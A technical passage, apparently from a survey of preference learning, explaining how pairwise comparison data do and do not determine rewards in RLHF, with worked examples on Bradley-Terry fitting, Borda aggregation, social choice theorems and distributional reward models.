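Finding such a family is easiest when everyone agrees that some options are better than others, as with more fruit or a better chance of a larger prize. *Preference Identification* gives school places as an example without such agreement, because people rank schools differently. The same is true of answers to the tenant, since more detail or warmth isn't always better. Chambers and colleagues show that expected-utility preferences over lotteries form a closed family even without such agreement, as long as the person isn't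 indifferent between all the prizes. A reward that is a weighted sum of features has the same mathematical form, so the result also applies to it if the features vary freely and the weights are not all zero. It is harder to tell whether the rewards a large neural network can represent form a closed family, because the network may be flexible enough for its reward to rise and fall between the tested answers.

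### Allowing for mistakes

Real annotators slip, and then perhaps no preference in the family fits all their judgements. For this case Chambers and colleagues propose choosing the preference that contradicts the fewest judgements. The quantity to minimise is

disagreement = (judgements that contradict the candidate) / (all judgements)

This is a version of the Kemeny distance, a measure of how far apart two rankings are. In the tenant's answers that the Bradley-Terry model fitted poorly, A beat B in 80 of 100 comparisons, B beat C in 75 of 100, and A beat C in 80 of 100.

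| Order | Judgements contradicted, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 65 |
| A, C, B | 115 |
| B, A, C | 125 |
| C, A, B | 175 |
| B, C, A | 185 |
| C, B, A | 235 |

The method picks the order A, B, C even though the three win rates don't follow the logistic formula. However, the estimate shows only the order of the answers, not how much better one is than another. A developer can try all six orders of three answers, but ten answers have more than 3.6 million possible orders.

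Chambers and colleagues proved that the estimate converges to the true preference if the experimenter draws options at random from the whole range, ties almost never occur, and the candidates form a closed family of locally strict preferences. Their only assumption about mistakes is that the person chooses the better option more than half the time. The rate of mistakes can vary from pair to pair, and the experimenter needn't know it, whereas the Bradley-Terry model assumes a formula for it.

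Annotators must choose the better option more than half the time for every pair. If most of them make the same mistake about a pair, collecting more comparisons will only reinforce it.

The number of comparisons needed depends on how much less a wrong preference agrees with the judgements than the true one does. Let r be the smallest drop in expected agreement when the true preference is replaced by one at least a distance η away. If the candidate preferences are not too varied, the number of comparisons needed for a given level of confidence is at most proportional to 1/r². Suppose the true preference agrees with 70% of judgements. If the best alternative at least η away agrees with 68%, r is 0.02 and 1/r² is 2,500. If it agrees with 69.5%, r is 0.005 and 1/r² is 40,000.

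For expected utility over three prizes, Chambers and colleagues derived a guaranteed sample size that grows as 1/η²⁰, where η is the permitted error, when mistakes become more common as the utility gap narrows. Halving the permitted error would then multiply the guaranteed sample size by about a million. This is an upper limit, and the method may need much less data in practice, but the limit is too large to be useful for planning how much data to collect.

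### Exact answers from a finite record

Convergence theorems describe what happens in the long run, so an economist can't use them to tell when a particular prediction has become safe. Kübler, Malhotra and Polemarchakis looked for predictions that can be proved from a finite record of choices. They began with pairs, where the argument is short.

Suppose a shopper's utility from a kilos of apples and b kilos of pears is a × b. The shopper prefers three kilos of each, with a utility of 9, to two kilos of apples and four of pears, with a utility of 8. An economist who doesn't know this has never seen the shopper choose between those two baskets, but has seen the shopper choose 2.95 kilos of each fruit over 2.05 kilos of apples and 4.05 of pears. The chosen basket is slightly smaller than three kilos of each, and the rejected one is slightly larger than the basket of two and four. If the shopper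 prefers more fruit to less, the economist can infer the untested choice with certainty. Kübler, Malhotra and Polemarchakis (2020), in *Identification of preferences, demand and equilibrium with finite data*, proved that for continuous preferences of this kind, a finite number of comparisons determines which option is preferred in all but an arbitrarily small share of pairs.

For purchases from a budget, the proof is harder and depends on Mas-Colell's theorem. If the preference is smooth and the observed baskets come close to every possible basket, then whenever the shopper strictly prefers basket x to basket y, the record will eventually contain a chain of purchases that proves it. An economist can also predict what the shopper will buy at new prices to within any chosen margin, and can calculate the margin from the purchases so far. But nobody can say in advance how many purchases will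 be enough, because after any fixed number there are still pairs of baskets, close to a tie, for which the record does not show which the shopper prefers.

The same paper also shows that an economist who sees only a market's total purchases, its prices and everyone's incomes can work out each person's preference from enough observations. When one person's income rises and the others' incomes stay the same, the change in total purchases shows how that person spends extra money. This can fail if incomes vary only within a limited range, because one person might want a little more of a good and another a little less, leaving every observed total the same.

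All these results about budgets need the Lipschitz condition or something stronger, and Malhotra and colleagues stress that a finite number of purchases cannot test it. The same is true of the assumption that people strictly prefer mixtures. Indifference curves could squeeze together too fast between any two observed baskets without changing any purchase seen so far. The 2022 version of the paper assumes smoothness instead, which purchases can contradict but never confirm.

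The Lipschitz condition also matters for learning from random samples. Kübler and colleagues cite a 2006 result by Eyal Beigman and Rakesh Vohra on whether a learner can, with high probability, get demand approximately right. Without further restrictions on preferences, there are too many possible demand functions for this to work, but the Lipschitz condition makes it possible.

### The right order with the wrong numbers

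Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023), in *Recovering Utility*, warn that fitted utilities can converge to the wrong function even when the preferences they represent converge to the right one. For example, suppose an economist fits the true utility after one observation, half of it after two, a third of it after three, and so on. Each function ranks the options correctly, but the functions converge to zero everywhere, which represents total indifference. The paper gives conditions that rule this out for several standard models of choice under uncertainty. The conditions rely on amounts of money, where everyone can agree that a larger payment in every circumstance is better.

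### One preference throughout

Every theorem in this section assumes that the person has a stable preference and that their choices follow it, apart from random slips. More data help only because each new choice is evidence about the same preference as the earlier ones. Kübler and colleagues point out that when a person's choices contradict each other, the failed consistency test doesn't show in what way the person is irrational, or how far and in what direction their tastes have changed.

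A change in how an annotator chooses also doesn't always show up as a contradiction. Suppose an annotator chooses C over B 90% of the time until the instructions change halfway through the work, and 20% of the time afterwards. C wins 55% of the comparisons overall, so the disagreement-minimising method ranks C above B, even though the annotator usually chooses B under the current instructions.

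## What do comparison data fix about a reward?

Choices between guaranteed outcomes show only how a person ranks those outcomes, no matter how many choices a developer collects. But training on average reward also requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another.

Suppose annotators judge three drafts of the tenant's letter to the landlord. They prefer a letter that cites the right law to a plain letter 80% of the time, and a plain letter to one addressed to the wrong landlord 99% of the time. One version of the assistant always writes the plain letter. Another cites the right law 75% of the time and addresses the letter to the wrong landlord the other 25%. The ranking of the letters doesn't show which version is better, because that depends on whether a 75% chance of the improvement outweighs a 25% chance of the mistake.

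### Sizes from frequencies

In the Bradley-Terry model, the sizes of reward gaps come from choice frequencies and an assumed noise curve. With logistic noise, the gap behind a 99% preference is 3.3 times the gap behind an 80% preference. With Thurstone's normal noise, the ratio is only 2.8.

| Noise | Gap behind 80% | Gap behind 99% | Average gain from the riskier version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.39 | 4.60 | −0.11 |
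| Normal | 0.84 | 2.33 | +0.05 |

The same judgements favour the plain letter under one curve and the riskier version under the other. More comparisons would do little to show which curve is right, because under both, annotators should rarely prefer the misaddressed letter to the one that cites the law. The predicted rates are about one time in 400 and one time in 1,300.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that comparisons with logistic noise reveal more about a reward than perfect comparisons do, because the rate of mistakes depends on the size of the gap in reward between the two answers. They stress that this relies heavily on the exact form of the noise. If annotators picked the worse answer 10% of the time whatever the pair, the better answer would always have a 90% win rate, and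 the data would show only the order of the answers, as perfect comparisons do.

The noise in annotators' choices also sets the unit of reward. If better-trained annotators had the same values but chose with half as much noise, the odds of their preferring A to B would rise from 4:1 to 16:1, and every gap between fitted rewards would double. With the same KL penalty, doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving β, which in the earlier example raised A's share of the policy's answers from 63% to 90%.

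### Sizes from lotteries

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to measure gaps in utility without a noise curve, by offering people lotteries. If A has a utility of 1 and C has a utility of 0, then B's utility is the probability p at which a person is indifferent between getting B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. Someone whose utilities for A, B and C are 10, 9 and 0 is indifferent when p is 90%, and someone whose utilities are 10, 1 and 0 is indifferent when p is 10%.

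The method works if the person ranks all lotteries consistently, doesn't change preference abruptly as the probabilities change, and satisfies the independence axiom. This axiom requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, never changes which of the two the person prefers. The choices then determine the utilities except for their zero point and unit.

The fitted rewards of 2.48, 1.10 and 0 imply that an annotator would be indifferent between getting the middle answer for certain and a lottery with a 44% chance of the best answer and a 56% chance of the worst. But nobody offered the annotators any lotteries, and they might not agree. If one of two copies of answer A had a spelling mistake, perhaps 99% of annotators would choose the clean copy, although hardly any would risk a legal error to get it. Choice frequencies measure how reliably people pick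 one answer over another, which can differ from how much they care about the difference.

Thurstone's full law allows for such cases through the correlation ρ between the two impressions. With equal spreads and a correlation of 0.98, the gap behind a 99% preference is a seventh of the gap with no correlation. The Bradley-Terry model has no correlation term, so it would give the spelling mistake the same gap as the letter to the wrong landlord. Training on average reward then uses that gap as if it came from choices between lotteries.

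Real choices between lotteries are noisy too. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) argues that random choices cannot test expected utility without some restriction on the randomness. Suppose 80% of people prefer one lottery to another. The experimenter then replaces each lottery with a 75% chance of the same third option and a 25% chance of the original lottery, and only 59% still prefer the first. If logistic noise affects each comparison, expected utility predicts this drop, because mixing cuts the utility gap from 1.39 to 0.35. If people instead differ in their utilities and choose without other noise, expected utility predicts that the share stays at 80%, so the drop would be evidence against the independence axiom.

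### What stays free

Even if the developer knew the noise curve exactly, comparisons would leave parts of the reward undetermined. Pairs identify only differences in reward, as Liu and colleagues note. Because annotators compare answers to the same prompt, adding a constant to every reward for one prompt changes none of the predicted comparisons, and the constant can differ between prompts. A score of 2 for the tenant's letter and 1 for a poem about a goldfish therefore doesn't mean that the letter is better. These constants don't affect the best policy under the KL penalty, but they matter if the developer uses a fixed cutoff, such as withholding every answer that scores below zero.

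The same problem arises within a prompt if annotators never compare some groups of answers with each other. Suppose they compare A, B and C with one another, and two answers in Welsh only with each other. Adding the same amount to both Welsh scores would fit the data equally well. A neural network still scores all five, using features that the groups share, but there are no comparisons to check the gap between the groups against. A few comparisons between the groups help only a little. If one Welsh answer wins three of its four comparisons with B, the standard error of the estimated gap between them is about 1.15, more than the gap between B and C.

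In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) use connectivity to measure this problem for any kind of reward model. Connectivity is low when two reward functions can nearly agree on the pairs in the data and still disagree widely about the answers that matter to the developer. They fitted reward models to 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on pairs from one of the four, UltraFeedback. Another reward model supplied the correct answers for the test.

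| Training data | Average reward gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasise safety, while UltraFeedback covers more general instructions. SHP had smaller reward gaps than either but much higher connectivity, and it gave better accuracy. This evidence is only suggestive, since the four datasets can differ in many other ways.

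### Rewards for courses of action

The reward for a course of action, such as a robot cleaning a table, is a sum over many steps, with later steps usually counting for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Skalse and colleagues classified the changes to the step rewards that different kinds of data cannot detect.

One such change is potential shaping. The developer gives every situation a number Φ and adds this amount to the reward for each step:

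γ × Φ(situation after the step) − Φ(situation before it)

Suppose Φ is 10 while the robot holds a cloth and 0 otherwise. Picking up the cloth adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the reward. Putting it down on the next step subtracts 10, which is discounted to 9 because it comes one step later, so the total is unchanged. If the robot never puts the cloth down, it loses 1 on every later step, and those losses, after discounting, also add up to 9. In general, shaping shifts the total by −Φ of the starting situation, which is the same for every course that begins there. The free constant for each prompt is the one-step version of this shift. If people also compare courses with different starting points, Φ must be the same at all those points for shaping to leave the comparisons unchanged.

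Skalse and colleagues' results assume unlimited data. For logistic noise, they also assume that the size of the noise is known.

| Data | What stays free |
|---|---|
| Comparisons of whole courses, logistic noise | Shaping with equal Φ at every start; rewards for steps the robot can never reach |
| Choices between lotteries over whole courses | The same, and the unit of reward |
| Comparisons of whole courses, no noise | The same as for lotteries, and possibly more |
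| Comparisons of all possible clips, logistic noise | Rewards for impossible steps only |

The last row includes clips of every length, even single steps and empty clips. Comparing only clips of equal length provides less information about the reward, because adding 1 to the reward for every step raises all their totals equally and leaves the comparisons unchanged. In a task that can end early, that extra 1 could lead a robot to put off finishing.

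Much of this freedom is harmless. Potential shaping never changes which behaviour is best, so a developer who wants only the best behaviour in the same environment can ignore it. But rewards for unreachable steps matter if the robot moves somewhere it can reach them.

Comparisons have an advantage here over demonstrations. An expert's actions depend only on the average reward of each action's possible outcomes. If an action leads to either of two outcomes with equal probability, rewards of 4 and 0 give the same behaviour as rewards of 2 and 2. Comparing trajectories that contain those outcomes would distinguish the two sets of rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove that rewards learned from demonstrations can be arbitrarily wrong about an action once the probabilities of its outcomes change.

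### Unanimous labels

If A wins all 100 of its comparisons with B, widening the gap between their rewards always improves the fit, because no finite gap predicts a win rate of 100%. The loss per comparison is 0.13 at a gap of 2, 0.0067 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10. With a step size of 0.01, gradient descent widens the gap to about 7.6 after 1,000 steps and 14.5 after a million, so the learned gap depends on how long the developer trains.

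The data do rule out small gaps. If A's true win rate were 97%, which corresponds to a gap of about 3.5, A would win all 100 comparisons only about 5% of the time, so the gap is probably larger than that. How much larger the estimate is depends on the developer's choices. Adding half an imaginary win to each side, a common statistical correction, gives a gap of 5.3, while adding a whole win to each side gives 4.6.

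A very large reward gap can outweigh the KL penalty. With β = 1 and a gap of 10, the best policy multiplies the starting model's odds of giving A instead of B by about 22,000. The trained policy could therefore strongly prefer A to B even if the starting model almost never wrote A.

When each pair gets a single label, as in most language data, a reward model can learn choice frequencies only by pooling pairs that it treats as similar.

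### Other signs of a strong preference

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) uses further evidence to estimate the size of a reward gap. When a preference is stronger, people often choose faster, and annotators may agree more often or describe their preference as clear instead of slight. These signals are hard to compare across people, because one annotator's quick decision may be slow for another. ResponseRank therefore uses only the order of the signals, and can compare them only within similar cases, such as judgements by the same annotator.

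Suppose an annotator picks A over C in two seconds and A over B in six. The method ranks the gap between A and C first, the gap between A and B second, and a fixed gap of zero last. It then applies the Plackett-Luce model to the gaps:

loss = −ln[e^(g(AC)) / (e^(g(AC)) + e^(g(AB)) + 1)] − ln[e^(g(AB)) / (e^(g(AB)) + 1)]

The first term favours a larger gap between A and C than between A and B, and the second is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss for choosing A over B. With only one comparison in a group, the method reduces to Bradley-Terry. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 result by Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet that, under reasonable assumptions, a full ranking of the gaps determines a utility function except for its zero point and unit.

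In simulations where faster choices indicated stronger preferences, ResponseRank matched Bradley-Terry with 61% to 83% of the data. The researchers also tested it on MultiPref, a dataset of text comparisons with four annotations per pair. Using agreement among annotators raised the score on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points. Using the preference strength that annotators stated added only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance, and using response times worked poorly. Annotators also had to rate and justify their choices, which may have obscured how long they took to choose.

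Agreement between annotators was the most useful signal, but it is also the most similar to the choice frequencies that Bradley-Terry already uses. Measuring it requires several annotators per pair, so the method may not save any human work, even though it needed about 30% fewer pairs. Agreement also doesn't solve the spelling mistake problem, since people can agree about something trivial.

### When Bradley-Terry does not fit

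Suppose the developer finally compares A with C, and A wins only 70% of the time instead of the 92% that the model predicted. Pukdee and colleagues give the exact condition for the Bradley-Terry model to hold. For each prompt there must be a positive number h for every answer such that, for every pair that annotators compare,

(how often y beats y′) / (how often y′ beats y) = h(y) / h(y′)

The numbers h are the worths. The worths fitted earlier give A odds of 12 over C, but a 70% win rate gives odds of 2.3. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, state a similar condition for any numerical measure of how strongly people prefer one option to another. The measure can be written as differences in a single reward only if its values for A over B and B over C add up to its value for A over C, as log-odds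 do under Bradley-Terry.

Pukdee and colleagues also describe a way of producing data that always satisfies the condition. For each prompt, one source supplies the winners and another independently supplies the losers. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability among winners to its probability among losers. Any set of Bradley-Terry win rates could have arisen this way. If a developer instead makes each winner by correcting a mistake in the loser, the two are no longer independent, which they take as a sign that Bradley-Terry may not suit the data.

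If the condition fails, the usual loss still has a minimum. Let q be the true win rate for a pair and p the rate that the model predicts. The average loss for that pair is

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p) = H(q) + KL(q, p)

H(q) measures how unpredictable the judgements themselves are, and the scores cannot change it. KL(q, p) is the KL divergence between the true and predicted win rates, which is zero only when they match. Adding up all the pairs, with each counted as often as annotators compare it, gives

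total loss = constant + Σ (number of comparisons) × KL(q, p)

Minimising the loss therefore finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true win rates, with more weight on the pairs that annotators compare most. In the tenant's case, the result depends on how often the developer asks about A and C. The table assumes 100 comparisons of each of the other pairs.

| Comparisons of A with C | A over B (true rate 80%) | B over C (true rate 75%) | A over C (true rate 70%) |
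|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77.9% | 72.9% | 90.5% |
| 100 | 69.5% | 64.5% | 80.5% |
| 900 | 63.9% | 58.9% | 71.8% |

The annotators' opinions are the same in every row, but the fitted gap between A and C falls from 2.25 to 0.93. Uneven sampling can even reverse the order of two items. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and C 70% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. If the developer hardly ever compares A with B, the other two pairs determine the scores. The model then scores B above A and predicts that A will win only 11% of their comparisons.

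When win rates don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, collecting more data in the same proportions doesn't fix the mismatch. Pukdee and colleagues simulated judgements of 16 items, once with win rates that followed the model and once with win rates altered to violate it while keeping the same best-fitting rewards. In both cases, the fitted rewards approached the best-fitting ones as the data grew. After about 131,000 comparisons, the predicted win rates were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points where the model held and 6.6 where it did not.

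### Could any random utility model fit?

Annotators can be consistent even when the Bradley-Terry model fits their choices poorly. Around 1990, Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter worked out which choice frequencies a random utility model can produce when its noise may take any form. Such a model assigns a fixed probability to each of a set of consistent rankings, which may belong to different people or to one person at different moments.

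Any consistent ranking of the tenant's answers satisfies at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so in a mixture of rankings their frequencies add up to at most 2. The observed frequencies of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.30 total 1.85, which is within this limit. For example, 55% of annotators might rank the answers A, B, C, with 20% choosing B, C, A, 15% choosing A, C, B, and 10% choosing C, A, B. Other mixtures fit equally well. Given the first two win rates, a random utility model allows A to beat C anywhere from 55% to 100% of the time, while Bradley-Terry requires a rate of 92%.

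McFadden and Richter's general condition applies to menus of any size. It covers every list of menus, with repeats allowed, and every way of marking options on them. The proportions of choices that fall on marked options, added up across the list, must not exceed the largest number of marked options that one consistent chooser could pick. *Revealed Stochastic Preference* (Stoye, 2018) proves this in a paragraph. Data from a mixture are an average of consistent choosers, and an average cannot exceed the maximum. If the data are not such an average, a geometric argument shows that some list violates the condition.

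For choices between pairs of up to five options, checking every cycle of three is enough. Stoye notes that, in general, working out a complete set of lists to check takes far too much computation. *Random Utility with Unobservable Alternatives* (2023) adds that the condition works even when some choice frequencies are missing, but that some of its requirements are redundant.

*Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (Kitamura and Stoye, 2016) turns the condition into a statistical test for household purchases that doesn't require following the same households over time. In the earlier example of two weeks with opposite prices for apples and pears, a survey might cover different shoppers each week. If 60% of shoppers in week 1 buy a basket that would have cost less in week 2, and 50% in week 2 buy one that would have cost less in week 1, the shares add up to 110%. If both samples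 come from the same population, at least 10% of people must have inconsistent preferences. With more budgets, the test lists every consistent pattern of choices and checks whether some mixture of them could produce the observed shares. In British household data with five groups of goods, no mixture matched the estimated shares exactly, but the mismatch was small enough to be due to chance.

A group can pass the test even when no single order describes it. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) points out that a random utility model can violate even the weakest version of transitivity for random choices. If a third of annotators rank three answers ABC, a third BCA and a third CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two-thirds of the votes.

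## What does one reward learn from people who disagree?

Suppose 60% of annotators rank the tenant's answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Every annotator is perfectly consistent. The developer fits a single reward to their pooled comparisons, as if one noisy judge had made them all.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
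| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the Bradley-Terry fit gives B a reward of 1.55, A 1.24 and C 0. It predicts that A will beat B only 42% of the time, although 60% of annotators prefer A. If the developer leaves C out of the comparisons, the order reverses and A's reward is 0.41 higher than B's, even though no annotator has changed their preference between A and B.

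### Pooled fitting as a Borda count

The fitted rewards rank the answers by their average win rates. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this always happens when data is unlimited, all pairs are sampled equally often, and the reward function can give any answer any score.

Gradient descent stops when each answer's predicted wins equal its actual wins. For an answer with score s, the predicted average win rate is the average of logistic(s − r) over the scores r of all the answers, if a comparison with itself counts as half a win. This function is the same for every answer and rises with s, so the answer with the higher average win rate must have the higher score.

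Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count, after the 18th-century French scholar Jean-Charles de Borda. On each ballot, a candidate gets one point for every candidate ranked below it. With 100 annotators, A gets 120 points, B 140 and C 40. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation behind the result back to Zermelo.

They also state the result for unequal sampling, where an answer's score depends on how often it beats a randomly drawn rival. If the developer draws both answers in each pair independently from the same source, then

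A's lead over B = 0.1 × (share of A and B in the draws) − 0.4 × (share of C)

B comes first whenever C makes up more than a fifth of the draws, and training can change that share. If the policy starts with equal probabilities for the three answers, training on the fitted rewards with β = 1 cuts C's share to 11%. If the developer then fits a new reward to new comparisons from this policy, A comes first.

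Paraphrases have the same effect. If A and B each have three wordings and C has only one, C makes up a seventh of the draws and A comes first. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models tend to produce many variants of a few answers, so the number of near-copies may depend more on how the developer sampled answers than on what people want. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Ariel Procaccia and colleagues that reweighting the Bradley-Terry loss can make it robust to near-copies.

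### What the pooled labels leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgement but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is and which instructions they followed. In their example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its users, who are mostly from richer families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less.

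Suppose the grant information has a utility of 10 for the 20% of users who need it and −1 for the other 80%. Its average utility is +1.2, but it loses 80% of its comparisons. If its utility were only 2 for the users who need it, the average would be −0.4, and it would still lose 80% of its comparisons. So no method that uses only comparisons can determine whether the information raises or lowers average utility, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this.

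The Borda order matches average utility if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every answer. Otherwise, the Borda count in effect replaces a person's utility for an answer with the share of answers the person ranks below it, so strong preferences count for less. That hurts the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues note that giving full weight to the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

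Annotators can also gain from lying under the Borda count. If 21 of the 60 annotators who favour A rank B last instead of second, B falls to 119 points and A wins with 120. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, think this matters less when there are very many possible answers. They cite a study of classification in which about 10% of evaluators had to coordinate to change the learned model substantially. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a proposed defence that takes the median of several fitted models.

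### Learning a distribution of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed that the reward model should give each answer a distribution of scores, to show how far people's views of it differ. In one version, the network predicts a mean μ and a spread σ for each answer, and

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. This is Thurstone's law with no correlation between impressions. In another version, the network gives probabilities to a fixed list of possible scores.

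The second version can reproduce all the win rates in the 60/40 example. It gives A a high score with probability 60% and a low score with probability 40%, and places B and C between those scores, with B just above C. The developer can then see that annotators disagree about A. But the comparisons still don't determine how high or low A's two scores are, so A's average remains unknown.

The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which annotators judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The reward model received no information about which standard applied to which pair. The researchers then gave the model pairs of responses to "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers, and counted how often it scored the harmful response above the safe one. The cautious versions in the table score each response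 by the first percentile of its distribution.

| Reward model | Labels | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| List of scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
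| List of scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributions showed that the dataset mixed two standards. In the version with a mean and spread, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the two sets combined.

Learning a distribution reduced the preference for harmful responses only when combined with cautious scoring. The researchers tested only reward models, not assistants trained on them. Cautious scoring also penalises every answer that some people dislike, whatever the reason, so it would make the admissions chatbot even less likely to mention the Pell Grant.

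### Arrow's theorem and majority cycles

Social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, compares voting rules by their properties. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that some reasonable properties are incompatible. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking, and he set two conditions. If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking must put A above B. The group's order of A and B must also depend only on how individuals rank those two. The only rules that meet both conditions are dictatorships, in which the group ranking always follows one particular person's preferences.

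The Borda count violates the condition about A and B. The 21 annotators who moved C above B still preferred A to B, but their change put A ahead of B in the group ranking. A majority vote on each pair satisfies that condition but can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. This happens when three annotators rank the answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. In that case the Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

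Mishra (2023) applied Arrow's theorem and a theorem by Amartya Sen to RLHF in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*. Sen showed that no rule that handles all possible preferences can both respect unanimous preferences and let at least two people each decide some matter of their own.

These theorems constrain RLHF less than they may seem to. Both require a rule to work for every possible combination of preferences, but real disagreements may be simpler. If annotators disagree only about length, and each prefers answers closer to their own ideal length, an odd number of them can't produce a majority cycle. Arrow's theorem also assumes that the rule uses only rankings. A developer may not want the condition about A and B, because people who rank C between A and B may feel more strongly about the difference than people who rank A and B next to each other.

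Dai and Fleisig list further differences between voting and RLHF. Voters usually rank a fixed list of candidates to choose a winner. In RLHF, each annotator sees only a few of the unlimited possible answers, and the reward has to score new ones. They conclude that some of the standard conditions need rewriting for RLHF and others don't apply.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that a reward can match every majority preference only if those preferences contain no cycles. It also proves that, when at least three annotators rank answers according to Luce's model, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as answers are added. But noise alone can produce cycles. Three annotators who rank three equally good answers at random produce one 1 time in 18, and a long list contains many sets of three. A cycle may do little harm when the answers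 in it are nearly equal in quality.

### Overruling a majority, or everyone

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) tested RLHF against two conditions. Pareto optimality requires the reward to rank A above B if everyone prefers A. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority's preferences on all pairs form a ranking the reward model can represent, the reward produces that ranking.

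In the 60/40 example, the majority's ranking is A, B, C, so the Bradley-Terry fit fails the majority condition. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with the same pattern, in which three of five people put blue first among their favourite colours but red gets the most Borda points.

A reward is Pareto optimal if it scores one answer above another whenever everyone prefers it. This holds if every answer can have its own score and annotators compare all pairs equally often, because the preferred answer then has a higher average win rate. But Ge and colleagues proved that Pareto optimality can fail for Bradley-Terry and a wide range of similar losses if the reward is a weighted sum of features.

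Suppose two-thirds of annotators judge only by legal detail and one-third only by warmth. In half the pairs, one answer has 1 more unit of detail and 2 fewer units of warmth. In the other half, it has 2 more units of detail and 3 fewer of warmth. The more detailed answer wins two-thirds of the time in both cases, so its reward must be higher by ln 2 in both. Only one pair of weights achieves this, −ln 2 for detail and −ln 2 for warmth:

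first kind of pair: −1 × ln 2 + 2 × ln 2 = ln 2

second kind of pair: −2 × ln 2 + 3 × ln 2 = ln 2

This reward falls when an answer gains both detail and warmth, even though every annotator would prefer the change. Adding a few comparisons in which one answer is slightly better on both features would hardly change the weights, because such small differences have little effect on the loss.

Hollender and Kraiczy proved that more flexible rewards don't guarantee Pareto optimality either. It can fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for some small neural networks. They arranged the answers to defeat each type of reward, so the proofs don't show how often this happens in practice. They also proved that, under some further assumptions, weighted-sum rewards satisfy Pareto optimality if the differences between the compared answers are equally large and spread evenly over every direction.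 The example of detail and warmth doesn't have this even spread, because every pair traded one feature against the other. A reward learned from evenly spread comparisons can still overrule a majority.

Ge and colleagues designed a rule that meets both conditions. It uses each answer's Copeland score, which is the number of other answers it beats by majority vote. In this example, A scores 2, B scores 1 and C scores 0. The rule fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it picks the answer with the highest Copeland score among those that a weighted-sum reward could put there without overruling a unanimous preference. The rule assumes that each annotator's own ranking could also have come from some weighted-sum reward.

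In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) dropped that assumption by allowing a separate correction to each answer's score and keeping the corrections small. The corrections cannot help with new answers, so they also penalised errors in the weighted sum itself. On a dataset with labels from individual annotators, the resulting weighted sum violated the conditions about 16% less often than a Bradley-Terry fit did.

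### How much average utility can be lost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, studied the cost of pooling in terms of average utility. They gave each person utilities between 0 and 1 and assumed that each person's choices follow their own Bradley-Terry model, with log-odds equal to k times the difference in utility. A method's distortion is the worst-case value of

(best achievable average utility) / (average utility that the method achieves)

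If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion much below k/2. Suppose k is 10, and about 4.8% of people assign answer A a utility of 1 and every other answer 0, while the rest assign A 0 and every other answer 0.01. Every answer, including A, then wins half its comparisons, so the data can't distinguish A from the others, even though its average utility is five times theirs.

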